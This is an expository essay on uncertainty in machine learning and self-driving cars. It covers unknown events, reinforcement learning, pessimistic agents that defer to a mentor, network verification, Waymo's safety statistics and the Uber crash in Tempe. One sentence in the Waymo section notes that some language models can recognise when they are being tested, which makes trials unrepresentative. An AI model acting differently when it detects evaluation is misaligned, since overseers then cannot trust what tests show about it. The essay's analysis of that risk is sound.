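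Astronomers faced this problem in the 1840s, when Uranus was straying from its predicted orbit. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and observers found Neptune close to that spot. Astronomers added the planet to their model and kept Newton's theory. Mercury strayed too, and Le Verrier proposed another planet, but there was none. Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit. Such a surprise proves that the model lacks something, but not that the theory behind it has failed.

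### Events without probabilities

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where they cannot. An insurer with records of thousands of similar houses faces risk when it covers one more against fire. The founder of a new kind of business has no such records and so faces uncertainty. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) quotes John Maynard Keynes's similar point that sometimes there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

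Writers on AI often call both problems Knightian uncertainty. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, equate the term with "unknown unknowns". But handling an event whose probability is unknown takes different work from handling one that is missing from the model. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that falters behind a trailer carrying traffic lights. If engineers have listed such trailers as a possibility but don't know how common they are, they can count them or plan for a range of rates. They can do neither for trailers they haven't listed until somebody notices one.

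The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, arguing that we may treat people as if they gave numerical probabilities to "every conceivable event" (quoted by Lehman and colleagues). This is a fair reply for listed events, since anyone who has to bet on an event reveals some probability for it. But the bet doesn't show that the number is justified, because two equally careful engineers might bet at very different odds. Friedman's claim also covers only "conceivable" events, so it doesn't address ontological uncertainty. Lehman and colleagues ask what basis a caveman would have for estimating the year someone invents the computer chips that now train neural networks.

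Samothrakis and colleagues propose testing machines on this with games whose rules, rewards, moves and observations can all change without warning. In the middle of a chess game, for example, rooks might start moving like bishops. In a harder version, an agent trained on chess gets five to ten demonstrations of backgammon and then has to play it. Because the designers chose backgammon in advance, such a test would measure how well an agent copes with something missing from its model, but not how well the designers cope with something missing from their own.

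### The case for a third kind

The argument that this uncertainty lies beyond ordinary probability has three premises:

1. A probability model covers only the events it describes.
2. An open environment, such as a public road, produces other events that matter.
3. Engineers can add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", but it predicts nothing definite, so evidence cannot update it properly.

By construction, a model covers only what it describes. If a classifier's only categories are "car" and "pedestrian", their probabilities add up to one even when the camera is facing a horse. Bayes' rule cannot correct this, since it never raises a probability of zero. But a model can describe events coarsely enough to leave nothing out. A model of raw camera images covers every possible image, including those of horses, though it may not assign them a sensible probability.

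Lehman and colleagues point out that neural networks produce an answer for any input, but there is no theoretical reason for that answer to be sensible when the input is far from the training data. Suppose a network has learned to separate edible from deadly mushrooms by the size and thickness of their caps, and is then given an unknown species whose measurements fall between those of the species it trained on. The network will classify the mushroom by interpolation, though a sensible person would avoid eating it.

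How often important unlisted events occur in an open environment is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the place. Gansch and Adee consider ontological uncertainty the main reason self-driving cars are so hard to validate, since rare situations form a long tail. They add that engineers can never completely disregard it on an open road. Safety standards have begun to reflect this. The older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, in which a part departs from its specification, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. According to Gansch and Adee, the preliminary version of ISO 21448 calls for sufficiently reducing unknown unsafe scenarios.

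Statisticians have a partial method for showing that unknown situations have become rare enough, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a test fleet has logged 100,000 unusual encounters and sorted them by type, and 50 of the types have occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a type not yet seen is 50 in 100,000, or 1 in 2,000. So engineers can sometimes justify a probability for "something not on our list" without being able to name anything that belongs there. The estimate assumes that the environment stays the same, and it does not measure how dangerous the new type will be.

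The claim about the catch-all is only partly right. In a worked safety analysis, Gansch and Adee add an "unknown" category to a camera system that recognises cars and pedestrians. They assume that 60% of the objects it encounters are cars, 30% pedestrians and 10% unknown. The system reports nothing for 4.5% of the cars and pedestrians, but for 70% of the unknown objects. (Their figures for unknown objects add up to 0.9 instead of 1, presumably by mistake.) If an object is present and the system reports nothing, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the object is unknown from 10% to 63%.

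Evidence can therefore update a catch-all. The problem is that the result depends on the 70%, which describes how the camera will treat objects that nobody has listed. At 20%, the same report would raise the probability only to 33%, and at 4.5%, the probability would stay at 10%.

The guess matters less when the evidence is very improbable under every listed hypothesis. Suppose a catch-all starts at 1%, and then something happens that has a one-in-a-million chance under each listed hypothesis. Even if its chance under the catch-all is only one in a thousand, the probability of the catch-all rises to 91%. The catch-all can therefore serve as an alarm, but it doesn't predict what will happen next, so it provides no basis for choosing between braking and steering. Lehman and colleagues make the same complaint about existing methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs, which don't settle how the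 machine should respond.

So the premises do not rule out using probability for this uncertainty. But the probabilities may rest on guesses, and engineers would have an alarm without a plan for how to respond to it.

### What reinforcement learning leaves out

Lehman and colleagues mainly criticize reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They argue that several conventions of its standard formalism, the Markov decision process, together describe a world without surprises.

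The formalism usually assumes that the agent will work in the same unchanging environment in which it trained. It also discounts the future. The agent maximises

*G* = *R*₁ + *γR*₂ + *γ*²*R*₃ + …

where *R* is the reward at each step and *γ* is a number below one. With *γ* = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its face value. At ten decisions a second, the agent is practically indifferent to anything more than 100 seconds ahead.

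Training is also split into separate episodes, and the consequences of one don't carry over to the next, so a robot may learn to finish each task slightly faster while wearing out its motors. Because training usually aims for the best average, a taxi that averages 40 minutes scores the same whether its trips vary by five minutes or twenty. Training a single agent also hides the risk that a whole fleet running the same software will fail together.

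Some of these problems don't involve missing events. An engineer can address them within a Markov decision process by discounting less or by penalising motor wear or variation. The remaining criticism concerns the extensions meant to make agents robust. Some give ranges for uncertain probabilities, while others add noise to the observations or train the agent on many varied tasks. In each case, according to Lehman and colleagues, a researcher must specify beforehand how the world may vary, and the agent is robust only to that kind of variation.

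Lehman and colleagues take biological evolution as their model of something better. Zebra mussels from Europe reached the Great Lakes in the ballast tanks of ships and thrived there, though nothing had prepared them for North America. Evolution keeps producing varied organisms, each in effect a bet on how to survive, and the ones that fail die out. The example shows that a system can withstand events that nobody listed in advance, without representing them. But evolution filters out bad designs only through deaths. Even trilobites went extinct, after flourishing for over 200 million years, and the mussels are a selected success, since an unknown number of other species arrived somewhere new and perished. A car maker cannot filter its designs that way on public roads. It could do so in simulation, but then somebody has to program the surprises. Lehman and colleagues offer research directions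 but no algorithm.

### Acting where prediction fails

Darryn Reid, a scientist at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, defines autonomy as the ability to cope with the unforeseen. In a 2016 talk, *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments*, he called this ability plasticity and said a machine is autonomous only to the extent that it has it. He put the number of truly autonomous systems ready for deployment by that standard at "precisely zero".

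Driverless taxis have since become common in several cities. Reid argues in *An Autonomy Interrogative* (2018) that such commercial systems work only because their operators keep conditions predictable. This is a fair description of a taxi confined to districts its operator has mapped. But the claim is hard to refute, because whenever a machine succeeds, one can say that its surroundings must have been predictable.

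Part of Reid's mathematical case is mistaken. He argues that more data do not help with strongly unpredictable processes, and his examples include Bernoulli systems, which he classes as non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if, roughly, one long run of it has the same averages as the whole range of its possible states, so that more data reveal its statistics. In standard mathematics, every Bernoulli system is ergodic. Repeated coin tosses are one example. Nobody can predict the next toss, but a long record reveals the coin's bias. Data lose their value when the rules of a process change, which can happen whether or not the process is predictable.

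Reid's practical advice, which does not depend on this argument, is that a machine should first protect itself against outcomes it could not survive, and then risk what it can safely lose on chances of a large gain. He borrows this strategy from investors who put most of their money into very safe assets and a little into long shots. It doesn't require forecasting events, but it does require identifying the outcomes the machine could not survive.

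An example from Lehman and colleagues shows why this can work. An aircraft with spare fuel is safer in many unexpected situations. The fuel guards against running out, whether the delay comes from a headwind, a closed runway or something nobody has thought of. Designing this kind of hedge requires knowing which disasters to prevent, but not everything that could cause them. Such hedges are harder to find for a car, since even stopping is dangerous in the wrong place.

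### Adding events as they turn up

In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose that when someone discovers a new possibility, the old events should keep their probabilities relative to one another. Suppose an engineer believes that 60% of the objects on a road are cars and 40% are pedestrians, and then learns that there are also horses. If horses get 10%, cars fall to 54% and pedestrians to 36%, so the ratio is still three to two. Bayes' rule takes probability from events that the evidence has ruled out and shares it among the rest in proportion. Reverse Bayesianism gets its name because it takes probability from the old events in proportion and gives it to the new one.

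The rule does not determine the 10%. It can also be wrong about the ratio, for instance if the horses are there because of a parade that has closed the road to cars. Karni and Vierø's later theory, from 2017, lets people anticipate discoveries by giving a probability and a value to outcomes they cannot yet imagine. Both theories keep a single distribution at any one time. But Bayes' rule has no step for adding an event, so reverse Bayesianism changes the rule for updating, which makes it a new framework in a modest sense.

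A machine also needs to decide what to do in a state it has just discovered. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, supply a rule for this. Many reinforcement-learning agents keep a table with an estimated value for each action in each state, meaning the total reward they expect to follow. When the agent of Zhu and colleagues enters a state missing from the table, it adds the state and gives each action the average of its values over the known states:

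*Q*(new state, *a*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *Q*(*s*, *a*), summed over the *n* known states *s*

If braking is worth 6, 8 and 10 in three known states, and accelerating is worth 9, 3 and 3, the new state starts with 8 for braking and 5 for accelerating, so the agent brakes. It then corrects these values from experience.

Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on the agent's regret, which is the reward it loses over the whole of its training compared with an agent that knew the best policy from the start. With *S* states, *A* actions, *H* steps in an episode and *T* episodes, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most of the order of

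√(*H*³*SAT*) + *H*⁴*SA* + *H*²*S*√*T*

The first two terms are the same as for an earlier algorithm that knows every state in advance, and the last is the extra loss from not knowing them. All three grow more slowly than *T*, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

However, the last term is larger than the first unless there are at least *H* × *S* actions, more than most problems have. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, it is about 14 times as large, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

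The assumptions are further from an open world than the title suggests. The number of states is finite and the actions never change. Every state must also be reachable from every other in one step, with a certain minimum probability, whatever the agent does. For a million episodes of 20 steps and a guarantee that holds with 97% probability, that minimum is about 1 in 4,300. The agent has then very probably seen every state within √*T* episodes, here the first 1,000, whereas a car on the road keeps meeting new situations. The assumption also rules out a crash that the agent can't recover from.

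Zhu and colleagues also assume that an unknown state is probably worth no more than the average known state. Assigning it the average is therefore optimistic, which they intend, because optimism encourages the agent to explore. This makes sense for the simulated spacecraft in their example, but not for a car with passengers.

### Pessimism and a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), by contrast, design a pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. It starts with a very large collection of world-models, each of which gives probabilities for the agent's observations and rewards after any sequence of events. It ranks the models by their probability under Bayes' rule and selects them from the top down until their combined probability exceeds a threshold *β*, say 95%. Then it chooses the policy with the best worst case across the selected models.

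Such an agent would try almost nothing on its own, so it has a mentor, either a human or a program that its designers trust. It tends to defer to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, and it always defers when every policy has a worst case of zero reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it defers falls to zero.

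Their main safety result concerns any event *E* that has never happened, such as driving onto a frozen lake. The collection contains a model of the real world. It also contains a twin of that model, which is identical until *E* happens and gives zero reward for ever afterwards. As long as *E* has not happened, the two make the same predictions, so no evidence can separate them and the ratio of their probabilities, *c*, stays fixed. If *β* is high enough, the twin remains among the models that the agent keeps, and any policy that would cause *E* at once has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that it ever causes *E* for the first time is at most

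(1 − *β*) / (*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the probability it gave to the true model at the start.

This is an impressive answer to the claim that probability cannot deal with events nobody has named. The designers don't have to describe *E*, recognise it or even think of it. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If *w* is 1 in 100 and the twin is a thousand times less probable than the true model, keeping the risk to 1% requires a *β* of 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone at first would raise *w*, so the agent could be less pessimistic.

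The guarantee also covers harmless novelties, and nearly every exact situation on a road is new. The twin of a complicated event has so little probability that the bound is useless, so in practice the guarantee helps only with events simple enough for their twins to have appreciable probability.

The true world must also be in the collection, which Cohen and Hutter make likely by including every model that a computer could run within some limit of time and memory. That collection is too large to use, and they acknowledge that the general agent is intractable. They also have no bound on how long the agent will take to match its mentor. The agent's beliefs are still ordinary probabilities updated by Bayes' rule, but its decision rule is different and uses the worst case over a set of models, much like the rules for sets of distributions.

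### Would hand-written software do better?

One objection is that these problems have little to do with learning. The unseen planet causes errors in a model that people derived by hand from Newton's laws. Hand-written rules that separate cars from pedestrians by size and speed would also fail on a horse. Gansch and Adee attribute the problem largely to the open environment, and Reid attributes it to interaction with others, whose plans depend on what they expect the machine to do.

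The objection is largely correct. If events the designers didn't list required a new theory of uncertainty, then every machine ever used in an uncontrolled environment would have required one. Engineers could mostly ignore such events because a driver or pilot was there to deal with them. Automation removes that person, whether the software that takes over is learned or written by hand.

Learning does make it harder to check how a system will handle unforeseen cases. Programmers who write rules can add a final rule for everything the others do not cover, such as "slow down and alert the operator", and a reviewer can check that it is there. An ordinary trained classifier has no such rule. It assigns every possible image to one of its classes, including kinds of image that nobody anticipated, and a reviewer cannot tell by inspecting it where its competence ends. But training on very broad data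 can prepare a network for unusual cases better than any set of rules. Lehman and colleagues concede this about large language models, which handle many situations that their developers never listed.

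## Uncertainty about what a fixed neural network will do

Engineers can read every weight (the numbers set by training) in a trained neural network and still not know what it will do with an image they haven't tried. The weights and the image determine the output by arithmetic, so the same image always gives the same output if the software adds no randomness. The engineers are therefore uncertain about the result of a calculation that nobody has done yet, rather than about chance or the outside world.

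Probability theory has trouble representing this doubt. Its rules give a probability of one to anything that follows logically from what is certain, so they assume that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. An engineer who is certain of the weights and the pixels should therefore be certain of the output, and breaks the rules by giving a 90% chance that the network will label the image a pedestrian. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

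As Pinto pointed out, learned perception also lacks a complete specification, so even a full list of the network's outputs would not show which were wrong.

Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) argue in *Towards Using Probabilistic Models to Design Software Systems with Inherent Uncertainty* that machine-learning components add "a new type of uncertainty" because it is fundamentally impossible to verify them fully. Yet their method represents this uncertainty with two familiar kinds, epistemic and stochastic (another name for aleatoric), and links them in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability at each node depends on the nodes that feed into it.

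Their example is a driving system that detects objects, estimates depth and assigns each pixel to a class. In one design, the object detector has high epistemic uncertainty on 14% of test images and high stochastic uncertainty on 16%. Its overall uncertainty is high in 41% of cases where only epistemic uncertainty is high, 57% where only stochastic uncertainty is high, and every case where both are high. If the two kinds are independent, the detector's overall uncertainty is high about 15% of the time. The diagram uses such figures to calculate how likely the part that plans the car's movements is to be uncertain. When depth estimation has high stochastic uncertainty, the probability of uncertain planning is about 10% lower with three separate networks than with one shared network.

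This is a reasonable way to compare designs, but it leaves out the supposedly new uncertainty. The figures come from test images, so they provide little evidence about images that nobody has tried. Serban and colleagues also write that more training data can remove epistemic uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with a fundamental impossibility. And since the method uses ordinary conditional probabilities throughout, it only extends the probabilistic tradition.

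Calling this uncertainty "fundamental" is too strong in any case. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different values. Because that number is finite, computing the network's output for every image is logically possible, but it would take far too much computation. By contrast, some questions about computer programs in general have no procedure that always finds the answer.

### Equal scores, different networks

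Since nobody can check every input, machine-learning teams usually score a network on examples they kept out of training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks with nearly the same score can perform differently on other inputs. They trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the 50 networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary photographs hardly predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

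D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test score leave many different networks equally acceptable. These networks fail in different ways, whereas a defect in the data misleads every network alike. In one set of skin photographs, for instance, doctors had drawn ink marks around the lesions they thought cancerous, and a classifier learned to rely on the ink. Networks trained the same way on such data should all share this flaw.

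The same thing happened with ten networks for detecting eye disease that differed only in the random start of their final training. Two of them gave probabilities that were almost equally well calibrated on the four camera types used in training, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth type.

These networks are old, and scale helped even when they were new. A larger classifier, first trained on 300 million other images, scored 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But on low-contrast images its standard deviation was still 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test.

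The result is a good reason to distrust a single score, but a weak reason to develop a new theory. Before training, ordinary probability can describe which network a random seed will produce. After training, the team can measure how that particular network handles pixelated images. D'Amour and colleagues recommend such stress tests. The tests cannot find a weakness under conditions that nobody thought to try, which is again the problem of missing events.

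### Proving what the outputs can be

The direct way to remove doubt about a calculation is to do it. Neural-network verification does this for a whole region of inputs at once, by deriving limits that the output cannot exceed anywhere in the region. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. Two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer of the network computes

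*y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂

and the next adds them to get *z* = *y*₁ + *y*₂. The simplest method tracks an interval for each quantity. It finds that *y*₁ and *y*₂ both lie between −2 and 2, and concludes that *z* lies between −4 and 4. But *z* is just 2*x*₁, so it never leaves the range from −2 to 2. The interval method loses this because it treats *y*₁ and *y*₂ as unrelated. If safety required *z* to stay below 3, the method could not prove it, although it is true.

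A better method, CROWN, writes each limit as a linear formula in the original inputs, so here the *x*₂ terms cancel and the limits are exact. Most networks also contain units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. When a unit's input could be either positive or negative, CROWN encloses the unit's bent graph between two straight lines, and the limits become looser again.

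If the limits are too loose to settle the question, a complete verifier picks a unit whose input could be positive or negative and treats the two cases separately. It computes tighter limits for each case and keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. Fifty such units can produce about 10¹⁵ cases. The problem is NP-complete for networks of this type, so every known complete method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

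Memory is the more immediate limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 gigabytes to compute bounds for a network whose one hidden layer held only 4 gigabytes of weights. Dividing the work between two processors halved the memory each needed, but made the bounds much looser for deeper networks. Another scheme divided only the stored weights and gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor. It reduced peak memory by less, but the team used it to complete a proof for a sizeable image classifier.

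Language models are harder to verify. According to *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), complete verifiers scale poorly to attention layers, which relate words to one another. The paper cites one method that its developers found intractable at the scale of BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* and still write that verification "remains an open problem".

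Their rules also show that a "known function" is a slight idealisation, because two programs running the same weights can round numbers differently. An input very close to a decision boundary may count as a failure in one program and not in the other. Ladner and colleagues therefore checked every claimed failure with one fixed version of the software. An engineer who wants a proof about a car also needs to keep the car's software and hardware unchanged.

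The greater difficulty is deciding what to prove. Engineers can state a rule for a whole range of physical situations when an aircraft collision-avoidance network has five inputs, such as distance and speed, but they have no such rule for camera images. The usual substitute is local robustness, which means that the network's label for one photograph stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Proving this can rule out some unexpected failures, but only for images that are almost identical to that photograph. If the photograph shows a pedestrian, the proof doesn't cover the same pedestrian seen from two steps to the left.

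### Testing without a failure

Engineers can estimate how often a network will fail without analyzing its weights. They choose inputs at random from the conditions the system will meet and count the failures. Because the inputs are random, ordinary statistics applies even if the network is deterministic. Running a deterministic network twice on the same image gives no new information.

If the system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This means that a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 need not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the various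 rates were beforehand.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this rule to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. RAND's figures in the billions, such as the one Pinto cites, are for harder tasks. Measuring a death rate to within 20%, for instance, takes nearly 100 deaths, or about 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

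In 2016, even 275 million miles seemed unattainable. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had nearly reached that distance, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver. But the 275-million-mile requirement assumes no deaths, and Waymo's main safety figures count deaths and serious injuries together. A single fatal crash would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national death rate also covers rural roads and freeways, while Waymo has driven mostly in cities.

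The evidence is already strong for less rare outcomes, and gathering it did not require a theory of what the network computes. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction. That implies about three crashes instead of 58. The 95% upper confidence limit on Waymo's rate is about a seventh of the human rate.

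The formula's weak point is its assumption that every trial tests the same system. Waymo judges readiness separately for each software release, so its 271 million miles were driven by many different systems. Suppose one release had driven 10 million miles without a death. Based on those miles alone, the 95% upper limit would be 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. Miles driven by earlier releases are still relevant, since a new release probably behaves like the last one in most situations. But the formula can't determine how much weight to give them, because that depends on a judgement about the update.

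Updates can also fail to work as intended. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) describes a federal investigation into whether a late-2025 update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

The trials must also resemble the conditions in which people will use the system. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. Waymo had no collisions or injuries to report from closed freeway lanes, so the problem would not have appeared in crash statistics. The system itself can also make trials unrepresentative, because a car's perception errors depend partly on its own motion and some language models can recognise a test.

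### Failures on close variants

Even when trials are representative, an average failure rate doesn't show where the failures occur. A rate of 2% could mean a small risk in every kind of scene, or certain failure in one kind out of 50. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) aims to expose such patterns in large language models, using 544 elementary questions in families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

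The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Each also got at least one right answer in every family, so none lacked the ability altogether. But when a model had to be right on every try at all four variants, the five averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. For the weakest model, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points.

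Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter score also mixes two kinds of failure. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can fail when asked the same question again as well as when asked a variant. Only failures on variants resemble the problem of predicting what a fixed network will do with an untried input.

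Kelly and colleagues also built the families from questions that at least one of five earlier models had answered wrong, so the failure rates would probably be lower on everyday questions. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that models improved significantly on the test within six months. Still, an engineer whose system must perform a simple task thousands of times needs the stricter score. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than with text.

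### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

Some researchers have instead tried to extend probability theory to facts that follow from what is known but that nobody has computed. The most ambitious attempt is *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of AI safety. They describe an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a mathematical language and keeps revising these probabilities while a separate process slowly proves statements true or false.

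The algorithm treats probabilities as prices. If it gives a statement a 90% probability, a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true sells for 90 cents. The algorithm sets its prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the prices kept failing to reflect a pattern that a fast program could find, some strategy could make such profits, so in the long run the prices must reflect the pattern. If no fast program can predict the distant digits of π, the algorithm will eventually give each possible digit a probability of about 10%, well before it has computed the digits.

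The claim that a certain network labels a certain image "pedestrian" is also a mathematical statement, so the algorithm could give it a probability of 90% without contradiction. This is a new framework because the probability can change with more computing time alone, whereas Bayes' rule changes probabilities only in response to new evidence. However, the guarantees apply only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

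Probabilistic numerics, whose programme Philipp Hennig, Michael Osborne and Mark Girolami set out in *Probabilistic numerics and uncertainty in computations* (2015), treats the answer to a calculation as an unknown quantity and each step of the calculation as a measurement. Suppose an engineer wants the area under a complicated curve between 0 and 1. The curve's formula determines the area, but the engineer evaluates the formula only at evenly spaced points, a distance *h* apart, and assumes that the curve varies between them like a random walk of a standard size. Bayes' rule then gives the same estimate as joining the points with straight lines, along with a standard deviation of *h*/√12. This is about 0.029 when *h* = 0.1 and about 0.0029 when *h* = 0.01.

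This approach keeps Bayes' rule and a single distribution, so it extends the existing theory. It avoids the paradox by leaving the formula out of the evidence and counting only the computed points. The result therefore depends on what is assumed about the curve between those points. If a tall, narrow spike fell between two of them, the stated error would be far too small. The same could happen with a network that fails on a narrow set of images.

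Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied such narrow failures in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They tried to estimate the probability that a small language model would produce a particular word when given a random input from a stated distribution. For an output that occurs once in a million inputs, direct sampling would usually need millions of runs to find even a few cases.

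One approach, importance sampling, chooses inputs that make the output more likely and then corrects the estimate for that choice. If the output occurs in one in ten of the chosen inputs, and each of those inputs is 100,000 times more likely to be chosen than under the original distribution, the estimate is one in a million. The other approach fits a distribution to the numbers inside the network and extrapolates to the rare case. Both did better than direct sampling, and importance sampling did best, but it works only if the search finds inputs that trigger the output. Extrapolation can give an estimate without finding any, which is what an engineer would want for a failure that nobody has seen. The tests used models with at most four layers, so neither approach is ready for use in certifying cars.

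### Ignorance that calculation can reduce

Uncertainty about a fixed network's output is epistemic, because a long enough calculation would remove it. The usual definitions overlook this remedy. Even Young's finer division assumes that the remedy is more data of some kind, but an engineer who already has the weights and the image needs no more data.

So standard probability theory does have a gap here, but the gap is older than machine learning and not limited to it. Programmers write cryptographic hash functions by hand, for example, and the code can fit on a page. These functions are secure only if nobody can predict certain facts about their outputs without an impractical amount of computing. If uncertainty about uncomputed outputs required a new theory, engineers would have needed one for ordinary software too.

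In practice, engineers can work around the lack of a usable theory of uncomputed facts by treating the network's output as unknown and testing it on random inputs. This ignores any information they could have got from the weights, and it is too slow for the rarest failures. A usable theory would give justified probabilities for failures that are too rare to sample and too complicated to rule out by proof.

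The missing specification is a different problem, which neither computing power nor a theory of probability would solve. One of Waymo's recalls in November 2026 followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Engineers could have computed in advance exactly what the car would do then, but they would still have had to decide whether it should keep going, stop or wait for the officer to reappear.

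## Perception errors inside a feedback loop, and stochastic models of them

A car runs its detector ten or more times a second on views that hardly change, so safety depends on whether the detector misses an object in isolated frames or in many consecutive ones, as well as on how often it misses. Engineers often summarise a detector's accuracy in one figure, such as the share of frames in which it misses an object, but that figure does not show whether the misses are consecutive.

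Suppose a detector misses the car ahead in 1% of frames, and ten misses in a row cause a crash. If misses are independent, the probability of missing all of any given ten consecutive frames is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. At ten frames a second, that would happen about once in 300 billion years. Now suppose a second detector also misses 1% of frames, so it gets the same score on a test that only counts missed frames, but each of its misses is followed by another with probability 0.9. The probability of missing all ten frames is then 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.4%, and a run of ten or more misses occurs about every four minutes.

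### Why the errors are not independent

In the simplest noise model in control engineering, errors average zero, have the same spread everywhere and are independent over time. The errors of a learned component can violate all three assumptions. They can be biased, as when a network overestimates every gap in low sun. They also depend on the scene. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) point out that a distant object covers fewer camera pixels, and that a dark surface can degrade detection by lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

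Perception errors persist when their causes persist. Glare can last for minutes, and a fixed network that misreads one frame will probably misread the next, which is almost identical. Averaging reduces such errors less than it reduces independent ones. If a distance sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 m, averaging 100 readings reduces it to 0.05 m when the errors are independent, but only to about 0.21 m when each error includes 90% of the previous one.

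A feedback loop can also make perception errors grow. Suppose a lane-keeping network has learned from recordings of human drivers, who rarely stray far from the centre of the lane. If an error moves the car half a metre to the left, the camera gets a view that was rare in training, so the next error may be larger. More tests on recordings won't reveal this problem, because the network's output doesn't affect where the recorded car goes.

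Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) show in *The missing link* how much a safety calculation can depend on assuming that detection errors are independent. They analysed a lidar-based detector in a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracking software forgets an object after nine misses in a row, and five more missed frames can cause a crash. They therefore counted an approach as dangerous if the detector missed at least 14 of up to 55 frames. In tests, the detector missed the car ahead in about 5% of frames. After adding a margin for sampling error and assuming independent misses, they calculated that at most 1 approach in 10,000 would be dangerous.

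They concede that the independence assumption fails for unusual cars, where a detector that misses the car once will probably miss it in every later frame too. If 1 stopped car in 1,000 were like that, the limit would rise to about 1 approach in 900. Whether independence is reasonable depends on the cause of the errors. Salay and colleagues accept it for errors caused by rain, but not for those caused by a car's reflective surface, which stays the same while the car is in view.

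### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the crash.

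However, it kept changing its classification of her. It labelled her a vehicle, then "other", and switched between the two several times before labelling her a bicycle, then "other", then a bicycle again. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for the software to collect new positions, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane with the traffic, as a vehicle or bicycle there normally would.

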